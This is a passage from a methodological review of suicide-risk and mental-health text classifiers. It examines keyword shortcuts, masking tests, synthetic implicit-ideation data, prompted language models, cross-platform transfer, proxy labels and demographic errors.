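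All of these tweets had passed a filter for suicide-related language, so such words were common in both classes, yet they still had some of the highest weights. The high weight for "myself" is more encouraging, because the word helps to separate people describing their own feelings from people sharing news. Other weights would not be useful on other data. "Williams" counted as evidence against suicidal thoughts only because the team had collected tweets around one actor's death. The model with the least data had 415 tweets, 12 of them suicidal. It gave a high weight to "depression is eating", a phrase that seems to come from a single tweet, and "chicago" counted as evidence against suicidal thoughts. It didn't correctly identify any suicidal tweets.

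Depression models seem to have the same weakness. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023) report in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data* that models trained on self-reported diagnoses tend to pick up direct discussion of mental health instead of subtler signs of depression. They therefore tried training on posts from before the diagnosis. This is only indirect evidence about suicide risk, but the depression labels come from the same kind of open statement.

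The source of the labels can change how useful vocabulary is to a classifier. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) examined stress detection with 12,906 English posts from four datasets. People had read and labelled the posts in two of the datasets, while the other two had proxy labels. In one of the proxy-labelled datasets, every tweet by someone who had announced a diagnosis counted as positive, whatever its subject. Hassan added short fragments of words to a classifier based on 154 features of style, such as punctuation and sentence rhythm. This lowered macro F1 by an average of 0.072 on the human-labelled datasets. It raised macro F1 from 0.504 to 0.567 on the proxy-labelled tweets, as one would expect if vocabulary is more useful for predicting proxy labels. But it lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.658 on the proxy-labelled Reddit posts, so the pattern doesn't hold for every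 set of proxy labels.

Abusive-language researchers have run into much the same problem. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted slurs and swear words in three datasets. In the Davidson dataset, 98% of abusive posts contained such a word, but so did 96% of normal posts. Only 22 of its 1,430 abusive posts had none, so a model trained on it has almost no implicit abuse to learn from. In the Founta dataset, 54% of abusive posts and 8% of normal ones contained such a word, so a keyword is a good clue to the label. A keyword search for suicidal tweets is likely to produce data like Davidson, while pairing r/SuicideWatch with r/teenagers produces something closer to Founta.

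Yin and Zubiaga report that models miss abuse that contains no slur and flag harmless uses of words, such as slurs that a group has reclaimed. At the school, a classifier might similarly flag a student's message asking which room the suicide-prevention assembly is in.

### Masking experiments

If a classifier depends on certain words, hiding them should lower its score. Several teams have tried this. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of three encoders to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation (*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*). Utsa (2026) separated posts on anxiety forums from posts on general ones such as r/AskReddit (*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*). Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) separated users of communities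 for seven disorders from control users on Weibo, a Chinese social network (*MATCHA*).

| Study | Task | Masked words | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulila and colleagues | Suicidal ideation, against the three other conditions | Reddit terms such as "throwaway"; condition names and related words, including "anxiety", "depressed", "schizophrenia", "antipsychotics" and "suicidal" | 0.969 | 0.965 |
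| Boulila and colleagues | Average over all four classes | The same | 0.844 | 0.753 |
| Utsa | Anxiety forums against general forums | "Anxiety", "anxious", "worry", "worried", "panic", "panicking", "depression", "depressed", "stress", "stressed"; medication names; names of anxiety forums | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| Jin and colleagues | Posts in disorder communities against control posts | Names of disorders; clinical terms | 0.953 | 0.936 |
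| Jin and colleagues | Posts on the same communities' users' own pages against control posts | The same | 0.842 | 0.833 |

The change from 0.969 to 0.965 doesn't prove that a suicide-risk model can work without explicit wording, because Boulila and colleagues set out to mask the names of conditions. They give examples of the masked words, not a full list. The examples include "suicidal" but no phrase such as "I want to die", which names no condition and so probably stayed in the text. If so, a post that read "I feel suicidal and I want to die" would have lost one explicit signal and kept the other.

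The test set also limited how far the score could fall, because 19,092 of its 22,380 posts, or 85%, were in the suicidal class. A program that answered "suicidal" every time would have a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92. A simple word-count model reached 0.945. The researchers drew on the r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers set, among others, but kept only posts that they could assign to one of the four conditions. With no neutral class, their model never had to tell a suicidal post from an ordinary one. Masking lowered F1 much more for the schizophrenia class, from 0.764 to 0.537, although that class had only 75 test posts.

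Utsa's drop was small for a different reason, because the classifier here had no direct access to the masked terms. Its 13 features were sentiment scores, counts of words such as "I" and "my", and measures of structure such as length and punctuation. Replacing "anxiety" with a neutral marker could change some of the sentiment scores but little else. At least one of the masked terms appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the control posts, so they would have been an excellent shortcut for a model that used them directly. The result can't show how well such a model would perform without them.

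In the same study, pronoun counts alone gave an F1 of 0.870. Utsa takes this as evidence of the self-focused attention that psychologists associate with anxiety, but it may simply reflect how people use the two forums. People on r/Anxiety describe their own problems, while people on r/AskReddit mostly ask others questions, and that difference would appear even if both groups were equally anxious.

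Jin and colleagues' model used word counts, so masking words removed some of its information. But much of the remaining vocabulary could still identify the groups. The researchers had found their control users by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping", so after masking, the model could still treat "breakfast" as a sign that someone belonged to the control group. Masking also removed little from users' own pages, where only 4.6% of posts contained a disorder name or clinical term.

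Hassan used a harsher mask, which destroyed the words and preserved only traces of the grammar. On the human-labelled datasets, the style-based classifier kept roughly 95% to 99% of its performance, so style was evidently enough for most of what it could do. Masking can't show whether that style reflects stress or just the kind of post in which people talk about stress.

A small drop in performance after masking means that the remaining features are enough to reproduce the labels. Those features may be subtle signs of distress, or they may be the topic and style of a forum. A large drop is also ambiguous, because masked text is unlike anything in the training data. Boulila and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own average, which fell from 0.844 to 0.753. They consider the model's score of 0.792 on the 54.6% of test posts that never named a condition more informative. That test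 is fairer because the text is unaltered, but it uses a different selection of posts and gives no separate figure for suicidal ideation. Utsa avoided the mismatch by masking the training posts as well, but this tests a newly trained model, which may have learned to use substitutes that the original model did not use.

Masking also leaves an explicit post explicit. "I've felt [masked] since March and I need to tell someone" is still a disclosure, and a model could learn to flag the words around the gap. The student's message about an easier year has no such sentence and no keyword to mask. Only tests on messages that were indirect from the start can show whether a classifier would flag a message like the student's.

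## Tests on implicit suicidal language

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind. They tested their BERT model, trained on r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, on DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,605 synthetic posts that hint at suicidal thoughts. The model's recall was 96.71% on held-out r/SuicideWatch posts and 88.47% on DeepSuiMind, where it missed 185 posts.

The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. Its cause is much less clear, because the two sets also differ in length, topic and authorship, and DeepSuiMind contains no safe posts that a model could wrongly flag.

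The researchers also tested two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, with three prompts each. The "bullish" prompt told the model to flag anything ambiguous. The "bearish" prompt called for more evidence but told the model to take indirect signs seriously. The "expert" prompt told it to weigh signs of risk against signs of coping.

| Model and instructions | Recall, Reddit | False alarms, r/teenagers | Recall, DeepSuiMind |
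|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.71% | 2% | 88.47% |
| GPT-5, expert | 84.76% | 14% | 51.71% |
| GPT-5, bearish | 89.88% | 15% | 56.14% |
| GPT-5, bullish | 99.98% | 82% | 99.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | 90.47% | 6% | 93.95% |
| GPT-4o-mini, bearish | 93.43% | 7% | 97.51% |
| GPT-4o-mini, bullish | 99.66% | 54% | 97.88% |

Song and colleagues report recall (R) and F1. Because the Reddit test set has almost equal numbers of suicidal and safe posts, the false-alarm rate is 2R/F1 − R − 1.

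GPT-5 found between 52% and 99% of the implicit posts, depending only on its instructions. The instructions that produced 99% also made it flag about four in five r/teenagers posts. The extra flagging isn't surprising, since those instructions give "I'm nervous about asking someone out" as an example of a suicidal message. By contrast, the expert instructions say that a post is probably safe if it mentions friends, hobbies or hope for the future. Many DeepSuiMind posts mention small pleasures by design, so GPT-5 may have judged them safe because it followed this rule closely. But GPT-4o-mini found 94% with the same instructions, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

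BERT did better on the implicit posts than GPT-5 did with two of its three prompts. The results therefore don't support a general claim that trained classifiers miss implicit suicidal language and large language models detect it.

### How GPT-4 wrote the implicit posts

Li and colleagues created DeepSuiMind with GPT-4. Their program first picked themes based on the association test, such as identifying oneself with death or feeling cut off from other people's enjoyment of life. GPT-4 then expanded these into everyday details, including pleasant ones like a warm coffee and heavy ones like staring at a blank screen. The program added one of 12 sources of stress, such as debt or academic pressure, and often one of the automatic negative thoughts described earlier. Finally, GPT-4 wrote a casual first-person message from these elements. In one version of the instructions, Li and colleagues told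 GPT-4 to express a wish to disappear and die without directly mentioning death. For part of the set, the elements came from real Reddit posts.

A post's label therefore shows what GPT-4 was told to write. No suicidal person wrote the post, and a reader might not find suicidal thoughts in it. Two raters with backgrounds in clinical psychology and counselling reviewed 40 examples and agreed that all 40 contained implicit ideation. Their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the rating form first told them that the message came from a person with suicidal tendencies.

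The published examples vary in how explicit they are. In one, the writer is worn down by debt and thinks about how nice it would be to stop, but adds, "I don't mean anything drastic." A cautious counsellor would ask about that, though it might only be exhaustion. Another names death and calls it comforting, which is close to an explicit signal. If many posts are like the second, BERT could have found them using the vocabulary it learned from r/SuicideWatch.

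Li and colleagues compared their synthetic posts with 1,200 real ones from r/SuicideWatch and found similar word lengths, sentence lengths and emotional tone, though the synthetic posts were about 40% longer. These similarities suggest that the style is realistic, but they don't show that people hint at suicidal thoughts in the way GPT-4 does. Testing that would require real posts with implicit signals, and those on r/SuicideWatch are mostly explicit. The researchers describe synthetic data as a complement to real observations, not a substitute.

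### Recognising a hint and replying to it

The set's creators used it for a different test, in which eight language models replied to each message and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable. A suitable reply had to acknowledge the person's feelings, avoid making them worse, go beyond generic reassurance, discourage dependence on the AI and encourage the person to seek outside help. For comparison, the models also replied to 309 real Reddit posts with explicit suicidal intent.

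| Model | Suitable replies, implicit | Implicit, with a hint | Suitable replies, explicit | Explicit, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 | 78% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 56% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 49% | 31% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12% | 34% | 66% | 84% |

The "hint" was an added instruction saying that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult. The models replied better with the hint, so Li and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is recognising implicit ideation.

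That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which responded appropriately to almost all the explicit posts but only half the implicit ones. It is less convincing for the GPT models. GPT-3.5 did equally badly on both kinds of post, and it can hardly have missed the suicidal intent in the explicit ones. The hint also raised Llama-3-70B's score on explicit posts from 66% to 84%, even though the intent in those posts was already plain. The hint probably worked partly by making the models more cautious, whether or not they had detected suicidal intent.

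Song and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they asked GPT-4o-mini directly whether DeepSuiMind posts were suicidal, it classified between 94% and 98% of them as suicidal, yet it gave a suitable reply to fewer than a third. A poor reply is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognize implied suicidal risk. The same problem affects tests of subtle cues in chatbot conversations.

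### A test set with no negative cases

Every post in DeepSuiMind counts as suicidal, so a model can't raise a false alarm on it. Precision is therefore 1 for any model that flags at least one post, and F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2 × 1 × R / (1 + R) = 2R / (1 + R)

For BERT, this gives 2 × 0.8847 / 1.8847 = 0.9388, which matches the 93.88% that Song and colleagues report. The F1 score adds no information beyond the recall, and it makes the drop look smaller. Between Reddit and DeepSuiMind, BERT's recall fell by 8.2 percentage points, but its F1 fell by only 3.5. A program that flagged every message would have a recall and an F1 of 1.00 on DeepSuiMind.

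Suppose someone added 1,605 equally gloomy posts by people without suicidal thoughts, and BERT still found 1,420 of the suicidal ones.

| Share of the added posts that BERT flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The published result is compatible with both cases. In the first, BERT would be a useful detector of implicit suicidal language. In the second, it would mostly be detecting gloomy language, and its F1 would be slightly below the 0.67 that a program could get by flagging everything.

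The missing negatives also distort the paper's measure of robustness, the cross-domain gap. Song and colleagues calculate it by averaging the absolute differences in recall and F1 between Reddit and DeepSuiMind. BERT's gap is (8.24 + 3.53) / 2, or 5.9 points. Their own system has a gap below 2, which they present as better generalisation.

The gaps are absolute differences, so a higher score on the implicit posts also counts as a gap. GPT-4o-mini with the bearish instructions did better on the implicit posts than on Reddit, and its gap is 4.8, not far from BERT's. GPT-5 with the bullish instructions has a gap of 14.8, nearly all of it because its many false alarms lowered its F1 on Reddit but couldn't lower it on DeepSuiMind. A program that never flagged anything would have the best possible gap, zero, because it would score zero on both sets.

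The published scores also contain small inconsistencies, which don't change the overall findings. One table gives BERT an F1 of 93.88% on DeepSuiMind and another gives 94.65%, although both cover the same 1,605 posts. The first table also gives a voting system an F1 of 99.77% and a recall of 99.94%. Because the dataset has no negative cases, a recall of 99.94% should give an F1 of 99.97%, which is the figure in the second table.

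### The two-stage system

Song and colleagues designed their own two-stage system to improve on BERT's recall while keeping its efficiency. BERT first scores every post, and the system accepts its classification if the post is short and the confidence score is high. All other posts go to a second stage, which has two alternative designs. In one, a language model classifies the post three times, once with each set of instructions, and the system takes a vote, using BERT's classification to break ties. In the other, a language model extracts features such as suicidal intent, level of distress and signs of a farewell, and the system combines votes from BERT and simpler classifiers trained on those features.

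On DeepSuiMind, the first design missed one post and the second missed nine. Unlike the bullish instructions, both designs raised few false alarms on Reddit, flagging about 4% and 2% of the r/teenagers posts, respectively.

These are strong results for the second stage, but they don't test the whole system on implicit language. The first stage classified 68% of the Reddit test posts by itself, while every DeepSuiMind post went to the second stage because, the researchers explain, the set is fully implicit. In use, the system would not have that information in advance. The student's message about an easier year is short, and if BERT classified it as safe with high confidence, it would never reach the language model. The experiment doesn't show how often BERT is confidently wrong about a short hint, which is the mistake the second stage most needs to catch.

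### Tests on people's own writing

An older study, *Latent Suicide Risk Detection on Microblog via Suicide-Oriented Word Embeddings* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), avoided synthetic text by taking its labels and its test posts from different places. The labels came from a "tree hole" on the Chinese social network Weibo, the comment section under the last post of a student who had died by suicide, where many people wrote about their own suicidal thoughts. Four doctoral students labelled as at risk any user who had expressed clear suicidal thoughts there more than five times on different days. The classifier then had to identify these 3,652 users from their ordinary Weibo posts, which contained far fewer suicide-related words than their tree hole comments. The comparison group was 3,677 users who had never posted anything suicidal.

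For a harder test, the researchers picked out 130 at-risk people in the test set whose ordinary posts showed no obvious suicidal ideation.

| Model | Accuracy, full test set | Accuracy, harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' model | 91.33% | 85.51% |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 88.00% | 76.89% |
| Naive Bayes | 69.59% | 65.14% |
| Support vector machine | 70.34% | 61.17% |

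All four models lost accuracy when the obvious signals were missing. The size of the loss is hard to interpret because the paper says the subset contained only the 130 at-risk people, but the scores don't fit that. If that were true, accuracy would equal recall, and an accuracy of 85.51% would mean an F1 of 92.19%. The published F1 is 84.77%, so the subset probably also included some users from the comparison group. Readers can't calculate what share of the 130 the model found without knowing how many comparison users were included.

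The best model also used pictures and details such as follower counts and posting times, along with the text of up to 100 recent posts per person. With text alone, its accuracy on the full test set was 88.56%. Like the Facebook study by Ophir and colleagues, this is reasonable evidence that months of ordinary activity contain some information about suicidal thoughts, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can detect them in one indirect message.

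Newer datasets use real posts and real negatives, but none yet fills the gap left by DeepSuiMind. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, collected posts from the social network Bluesky with search terms that included indirect signs such as hopelessness and burdensomeness. Two annotators without clinical training labelled 276 of them, treating news, jokes and posts about other people as negative. Llama-3-8B, a small prompted language model, found 36 of the 65 suicidal posts and wrongly flagged only 2 of the other 211. Its recall was 0.55 even though the annotators counted a post as suicidal only if the disclosure was explicit, so low recall is evidently not limited to implicit language. The annotators also had to label ambiguous posts as negative, so a model that flagged the student's message would probably have been marked wrong.

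Krishnan and colleagues included indirect wording among their positive cases. The methods they tested consistently performed poorly on the Ideation class, which contained 54 of the 516 Reddit posts. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling passive ideation from general distress, and note that even trained professionals may disagree about posts that express hopelessness or a feeling of being a burden. But the class is small and mixes direct wishes not to exist with indirect hints.

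The largest of these datasets comes from 20 Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided the chats into 13,312 segments and labelled each on a six-level scale that includes "no risk" and "depressive emotion". The negatives therefore come from the same groups as the positives, so topic is much less useful for telling them apart than when the negatives come from r/teenagers. They report that 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only implicit signals.

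That percentage depends heavily on the word list. It is based on 442 selected terms, 390 implicit and 52 explicit, but the full list has 2,142 explicit terms. A segment with an explicit term outside those 52 could therefore count as purely implicit. Many of the "implicit" terms are abbreviations, slang or sound-alike words that a regular member of the group would understand.

Wang and colleagues also masked every suicide-related term and asked prompted language models to rate the segments again. Macro F1 fell for 16 of the 21 models they list and rose for 5. Gemini-2.5-Pro went from 76.4% to 74.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 75.1% to 68.9%. The better models could evidently get a lot of information from the surrounding conversation. These scores cover all segments, so they don't show how well any model did on those that were implicit before masking. The researchers had also discarded segments on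 which their annotators couldn't agree, which probably removed many of the subtlest.

*CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose details of their identity, has the most promising set of negative examples. These are 153 r/SuicideWatch posts about loneliness or lack of love that don't mention suicide or death and met none of the C-SSRS criteria in two rounds of screening. The study's 654 suicidal posts come from the same forum, so comparing the two groups would be a good way to check whether a classifier flags every sad post there. But a simple keyword search might separate the two groups quite well. Testing implicit language would require a third group of posts, written by people with suicidal thoughts but without the words "suicide" and "death".

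Some work does not rely on a single message. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, for example, uses posting history and interactions with peers.

### Other explanations for BERT's lower recall

BERT's 8-point drop suggests that a classifier trained on explicit posts can miss a larger share of implicit ones. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to implicit wording, because several other differences between the two sets could have made it larger or smaller.

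The most obvious difference between the Reddit and DeepSuiMind posts is length. Reddit posts averaged 168 tokens (words or parts of words), and DeepSuiMind posts averaged 420. Song and colleagues limited BERT to 256 tokens, so it never received the last 40% or so of a DeepSuiMind post of average length. If the clearest hint came near the end, BERT would have missed it however well it understood hints.

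BERT may also have learned to associate longer posts with suicide risk, which would have raised its recall on DeepSuiMind. Of the Reddit test posts sent to the second stage for being long or uncertain, 80% came from r/SuicideWatch, compared with 36% of those settled in the first stage. This suggests that long posts in the training data were mostly suicidal.

Topic probably also raised BERT's recall. DeepSuiMind posts are sombre monologues about loneliness, debt and failure, and BERT had learned to separate r/SuicideWatch posts from teenagers' everyday chat. A sombre monologue resembles an r/SuicideWatch post much more than everyday chat, whether or not it hints at suicidal thinking. BERT's recall could therefore be much lower on short, casual messages like those in the school's inbox.

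GPT-4's synthetic messages may be harder for BERT to detect than real ones because their hints are unlike anything in its training data, or easier because the hints are more frequent and more obvious. The 88.47% result is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on BERT's recall for real implicit messages.

### A test that would settle it

A better experiment would change the wording and keep everything else the same. The following invented messages have almost the same length and topic:

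- Explicit: "Exams are too much for everyone at home, and I want to die."
- Implicit: "Exams are too much for everyone at home, and they'd be better off without me."
- Not suicidal: "Exams are too much for everyone at home, and they'd be better off without them."

If a classifier flags the explicit message but misses the implicit one, the wording is very likely the reason. If it flags the last two messages alike, it is reacting to stress or to the phrase "better off without". A few hundred such sets would show what a classifier responds to, but not how people really write.

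For that, researchers would need real messages from one setting, along with the writers' own answers to questions about suicidal thoughts at the time. They could then compare explicit messages, implicit messages and messages from people who were distressed but not suicidal, matched for length and topic. They should set the classifier's threshold in advance, so that they can't lower it afterwards to raise recall on the implicit messages. With 500 messages in each group, a drop in recall as large as BERT's would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

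## Transfer between social media platforms, groups and periods

Song and colleagues' test changed the length and authorship of the posts as well as their wording. Experiments that train a model on one group of real people and test it on another avoid the synthetic text, but the best-known ones concern depression or schizophrenia, not suicide risk. They are still relevant because they mostly use proxy labels similar to those in suicide-risk research.

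### Depression models on other platforms

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested them across several social media platforms. The classifiers performed substantially worse on platforms they weren't trained on. They also found confounders, which are differences between the depressed and comparison groups that a classifier can use as shortcuts, making it seem better at detecting depression than it is.

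The code that Harrigian and colleagues released lists five datasets for the project, two from Twitter and three from Reddit. For the Twitter datasets, the original collectors found people through self-reported diagnoses and matched them to other users of similar apparent age and gender. Yates and colleagues, who built one of the Reddit datasets, matched users by forum and posting frequency instead.

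When a model trained on Twitter is applied to Reddit, the rule for who counts as "not depressed" therefore changes, the users are different and the posts are longer. The change of rule may cause some of the loss in performance. Datasets from the same platform can also differ enough to weaken performance. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), BERT often transferred less well between Reddit datasets than models restricted to the symptoms on a depression questionnaire.

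*Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) describes confounders in one of the Twitter datasets, which covers 2012 to 2015. Fan accounts for the singers Harry Styles and Demi Lovato were unusually common in the depression group, apparently because people were discussing the mental health of young celebrities at the time. Daily horoscopes were unusually common in the control group. A classifier that treats "Harry" as a sign of depression will do well on held-out users from the same years. In the school's inbox, the name probably refers to someone the writer knows, so it would not help identify depression.

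The direction of these results should carry over to suicide-risk classifiers, which learn from similar data and can pick up similar confounders, such as the tweets about Robin Williams, but the size of the loss may differ. "I want to die" is worded the same way on Twitter and Reddit, while depression has no phrase that most people with it use. A suicide-risk classifier that relies on explicit signals might therefore keep more of its recall than a depression classifier if people on the new platform also write explicitly. But it could lose more precision, because people on Twitter also write "I want to die" to complain about everyday frustrations.

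### Newer models and newer tests

The classifiers in the older studies were mostly simple, but newer models can also transfer poorly. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four encoders to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. On held-out posts from the same collection, the average AUC was about 0.98. For BERT and RoBERTa, the two general-purpose encoders, it fell to about 0.64 on Reddit and 0.60 on Twitter. The other two did slightly better on Reddit, at about 0.69 and 0.70, but their earlier training included comments from the same Reddit collection.

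Those numbers probably overstate the effect of changing platforms. The Reddit and Twitter datasets had emotion labels, so Pall and Yadav converted sadness to depression, fear to anxiety, and anger to stress. A post by someone sad that a holiday is over would therefore be labelled as depression, and a model that correctly classified it as normal would be scored as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion is rough. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the original collection, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter.

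Overconfidence is a separate problem. Fine-tuned BERT classified only 46% of the tweets correctly, but its average confidence may have been as high as 97%, judging by the gap that Pall and Yadav report between confidence and accuracy. A team monitoring only the confidence scores would not have noticed the low accuracy.

Other recent results are mixed. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, a study of depression detection, reports an F1 of 0.918 for MentalBERT, an encoder trained on mental-health text, and a consistent drop when models moved to another domain. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that an encoder given extra training on Reddit posts about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder reached an F1 of 0.82 for detecting stress on Twitter and 0.81 on Reddit posts from varied communities. The encoder's way of representing text carried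 over, which is a weaker form of transfer than moving a finished classifier to a new platform unchanged.

For suicide risk itself, the closest recent comparison is by Song and colleagues, who found that BERT's recall fell by 8 points on synthetic posts. This drop can't be compared with the larger ones Pall and Yadav reported, because the synthetic set had no negative cases. Together, the newer studies confirm that classifiers with high scores on one dataset often don't score as well on another. They also suggest that the size of the drop depends heavily on how much the labels change along with the text.

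### Proxy labels tested on diagnosed patients

All of these experiments test one convenient label against another. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, instead tested proxy labels on people whom clinicians had examined. The condition was schizophrenia. The team built three datasets from Twitter, each copying a method that earlier researchers had used:

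- The *affiliation* set treated 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's account as having the condition.
- The *self-report* set contained 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis.
- The *appraised self-report* set contained 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets.

For each set, the team found control users with a similar number of posts, followers and accounts followed, and dropped anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. They then trained a classifier on word counts and psychological word categories. They trained a fourth classifier on posts by people with a clinical diagnosis and by healthy volunteers who had passed a psychiatric screening. The team tested all four on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers, none of whom had been in the training data.

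| Training labels | Users with the label + controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the test group | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 861 + 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 412 + 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 153 + 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 + 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

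The counts in the last two columns follow from the error rates that Ernala and colleagues report.

The team uses *internal validity* to mean that a model can reproduce its labels on data like its training data, and *external validity* to mean that it also works on the people it is meant to be used on, in this case patients. The affiliation model had the best internal validity and the worst external validity, so a buyer who compared the three proxy models by their cross-validation scores would have picked the one that worked worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing, because the model ranked a randomly chosen healthy person above a randomly chosen patient four times out of five.

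The model's weights help to explain why. The model treated "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks" as signs of schizophrenia, and swearing as a sign of not having it. These signs describe a support organisation's followers fairly well, but those followers include carers, clinicians and charities as well as patients. The model flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about a "mental screenshot of notes", and missed a patient who swore a lot. The label had poor *construct validity*, meaning that it didn't measure what it was supposed to.

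The appraised self-report model did better, but mostly because it flagged 23 of the 29 people, including all but one of the healthy volunteers. Its F1 of 0.70 on the test group obscures this problem, since flagging all 29 people would have given an F1 of 0.82. That is also slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model with clinical labels, which was clearly more useful than flagging everyone.

These results call for caution because the test group was tiny. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.51 at roughly 0.28 to 0.74, so the ranking of the two self-report models could easily be chance. The affiliation model's failure is too large to be chance, since even the top of its interval is only about 0.39.

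The platform also changed, from Twitter for training the proxy models to Facebook for 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers. Ernala and colleagues argue that language on the two sites was equivalent because average word representations had a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, where 1 is identical. Yet they later treat a similarity of 0.907 between the affiliation set and the patients' posts as a sign of distribution shift. They calculated the figures differently, but by that standard 0.84 is weak evidence of equivalence.

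The clinical model had a further advantage because 83% of the patients had supplied Facebook posts and the rest Twitter posts, while only 58% of the healthy volunteers had supplied Facebook posts. Guessing "patient" for everyone on Facebook would give an AUC of about 0.62. Some of the gap between the clinical model's AUC of 0.82 and the proxy models' scores may therefore be due to the difference in platform instead of better labels.

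For suicide risk, the nearest equivalent to the affiliation label is membership of r/SuicideWatch. Describing your own thoughts to strangers is much better evidence of risk than following a charity's account, so a model trained on that forum would probably have an AUC well above 0.20. But it can still learn the vocabulary of a support community, as the affiliation model did.

### Holding out people instead of posts

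None of the models in Ernala and colleagues' test had been trained on data from the patients they were tested on. In many studies of mood, however, the same people appear in the training and test data, which alone can produce impressive results. Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, repeated several published designs to see how much of the models' success came from identifying the user.

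One dataset had 27 people who filled in a daily wellbeing questionnaire, 2,368 forms in all. The model had to estimate each wellbeing score, between 14 and 70, from the person's texts and posts in the previous day. The researchers measured success by R², which compares the model's squared errors with the squared errors from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)²

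A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model that does no better than always predicting the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

| What the model used | How the data were split | R² | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Forms shuffled, so people appear on both sides | 0.48 | 8.04 |
| Only the person's identity | The same | 0.66 | 6.50 |
| Text | One person held out at a time | −4.66 | 10.61 |

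A model given only the identity of the person who filled in the form performed better than one given everything that person had written. People differ in their usual wellbeing, so a model that can identify someone from their vocabulary can score well by predicting that person's average. It cannot do this for people who were not in its training data.

The fall in R² from 0.48 to −4.66 exaggerates how much worse the model did on new people. R² compares a model's errors with the errors from always predicting the average score, and the two tests used different averages. The shuffled test used the average of everyone's scores. The test on new people used the held-out person's own average, which is much harder to beat and which the model had no way of knowing. The typical error rose by about a third, which is still a bad result.

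A second experiment, which classified days as high or low in wellbeing, supports the same conclusion. With the same cutoffs for everyone, models built for each individual were right 88% of the time, while a model tested on new people was right 46% of the time. The task was easy for the individual models because many people's days were nearly all high or nearly all low. When the researchers set the cutoffs separately for each person, the two figures were 53% and 50%. The models could barely distinguish a person's good days from their bad ones, although they could distinguish cheerful people from gloomy ones.

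Tsakalidis and colleagues point out that the danger is greater with the texts of 27 people than with less distinctive data from a larger group. The 230,000 Reddit posts, mostly by different people, should be less affected. Competition datasets with several posts per author are vulnerable, which is why Feng and colleagues kept each author's posts together. A vendor could report excellent results to the school after testing a system on new messages from students whose earlier messages were in its training data, but the students who most need noticing may be writing for the first time.

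### Gender, race and dialect

People held out for testing may still resemble the training population, so a good result can hide poor performance for some groups. Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, describe earlier work in which depression models performed worse for people of colour, who were badly underrepresented in the data. To look for causes other than underrepresentation, they analysed what people had written about in two Twitter datasets, one with 950 users and the other with 2,800. Half the users in each dataset had announced a diagnosis of depression.

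Researchers trained simple depression classifiers and measured how much of the writing on each topic came from users the classifiers got wrong. The topics with the highest error rates had little to do with mental health. Several were about pop music, including One Direction and Justin Bieber.

Some of these topics were useful clues for one group but not for another. In the larger dataset, users whom the classifier got wrong accounted for 95% of the One Direction talk among men of colour, but only 2% among women of colour. Mentions of the band helped the classifier with the many young women in the data, but seem to have caused errors for men. However, men of colour were the smallest group in that dataset, so one or two fans could have produced the difference.

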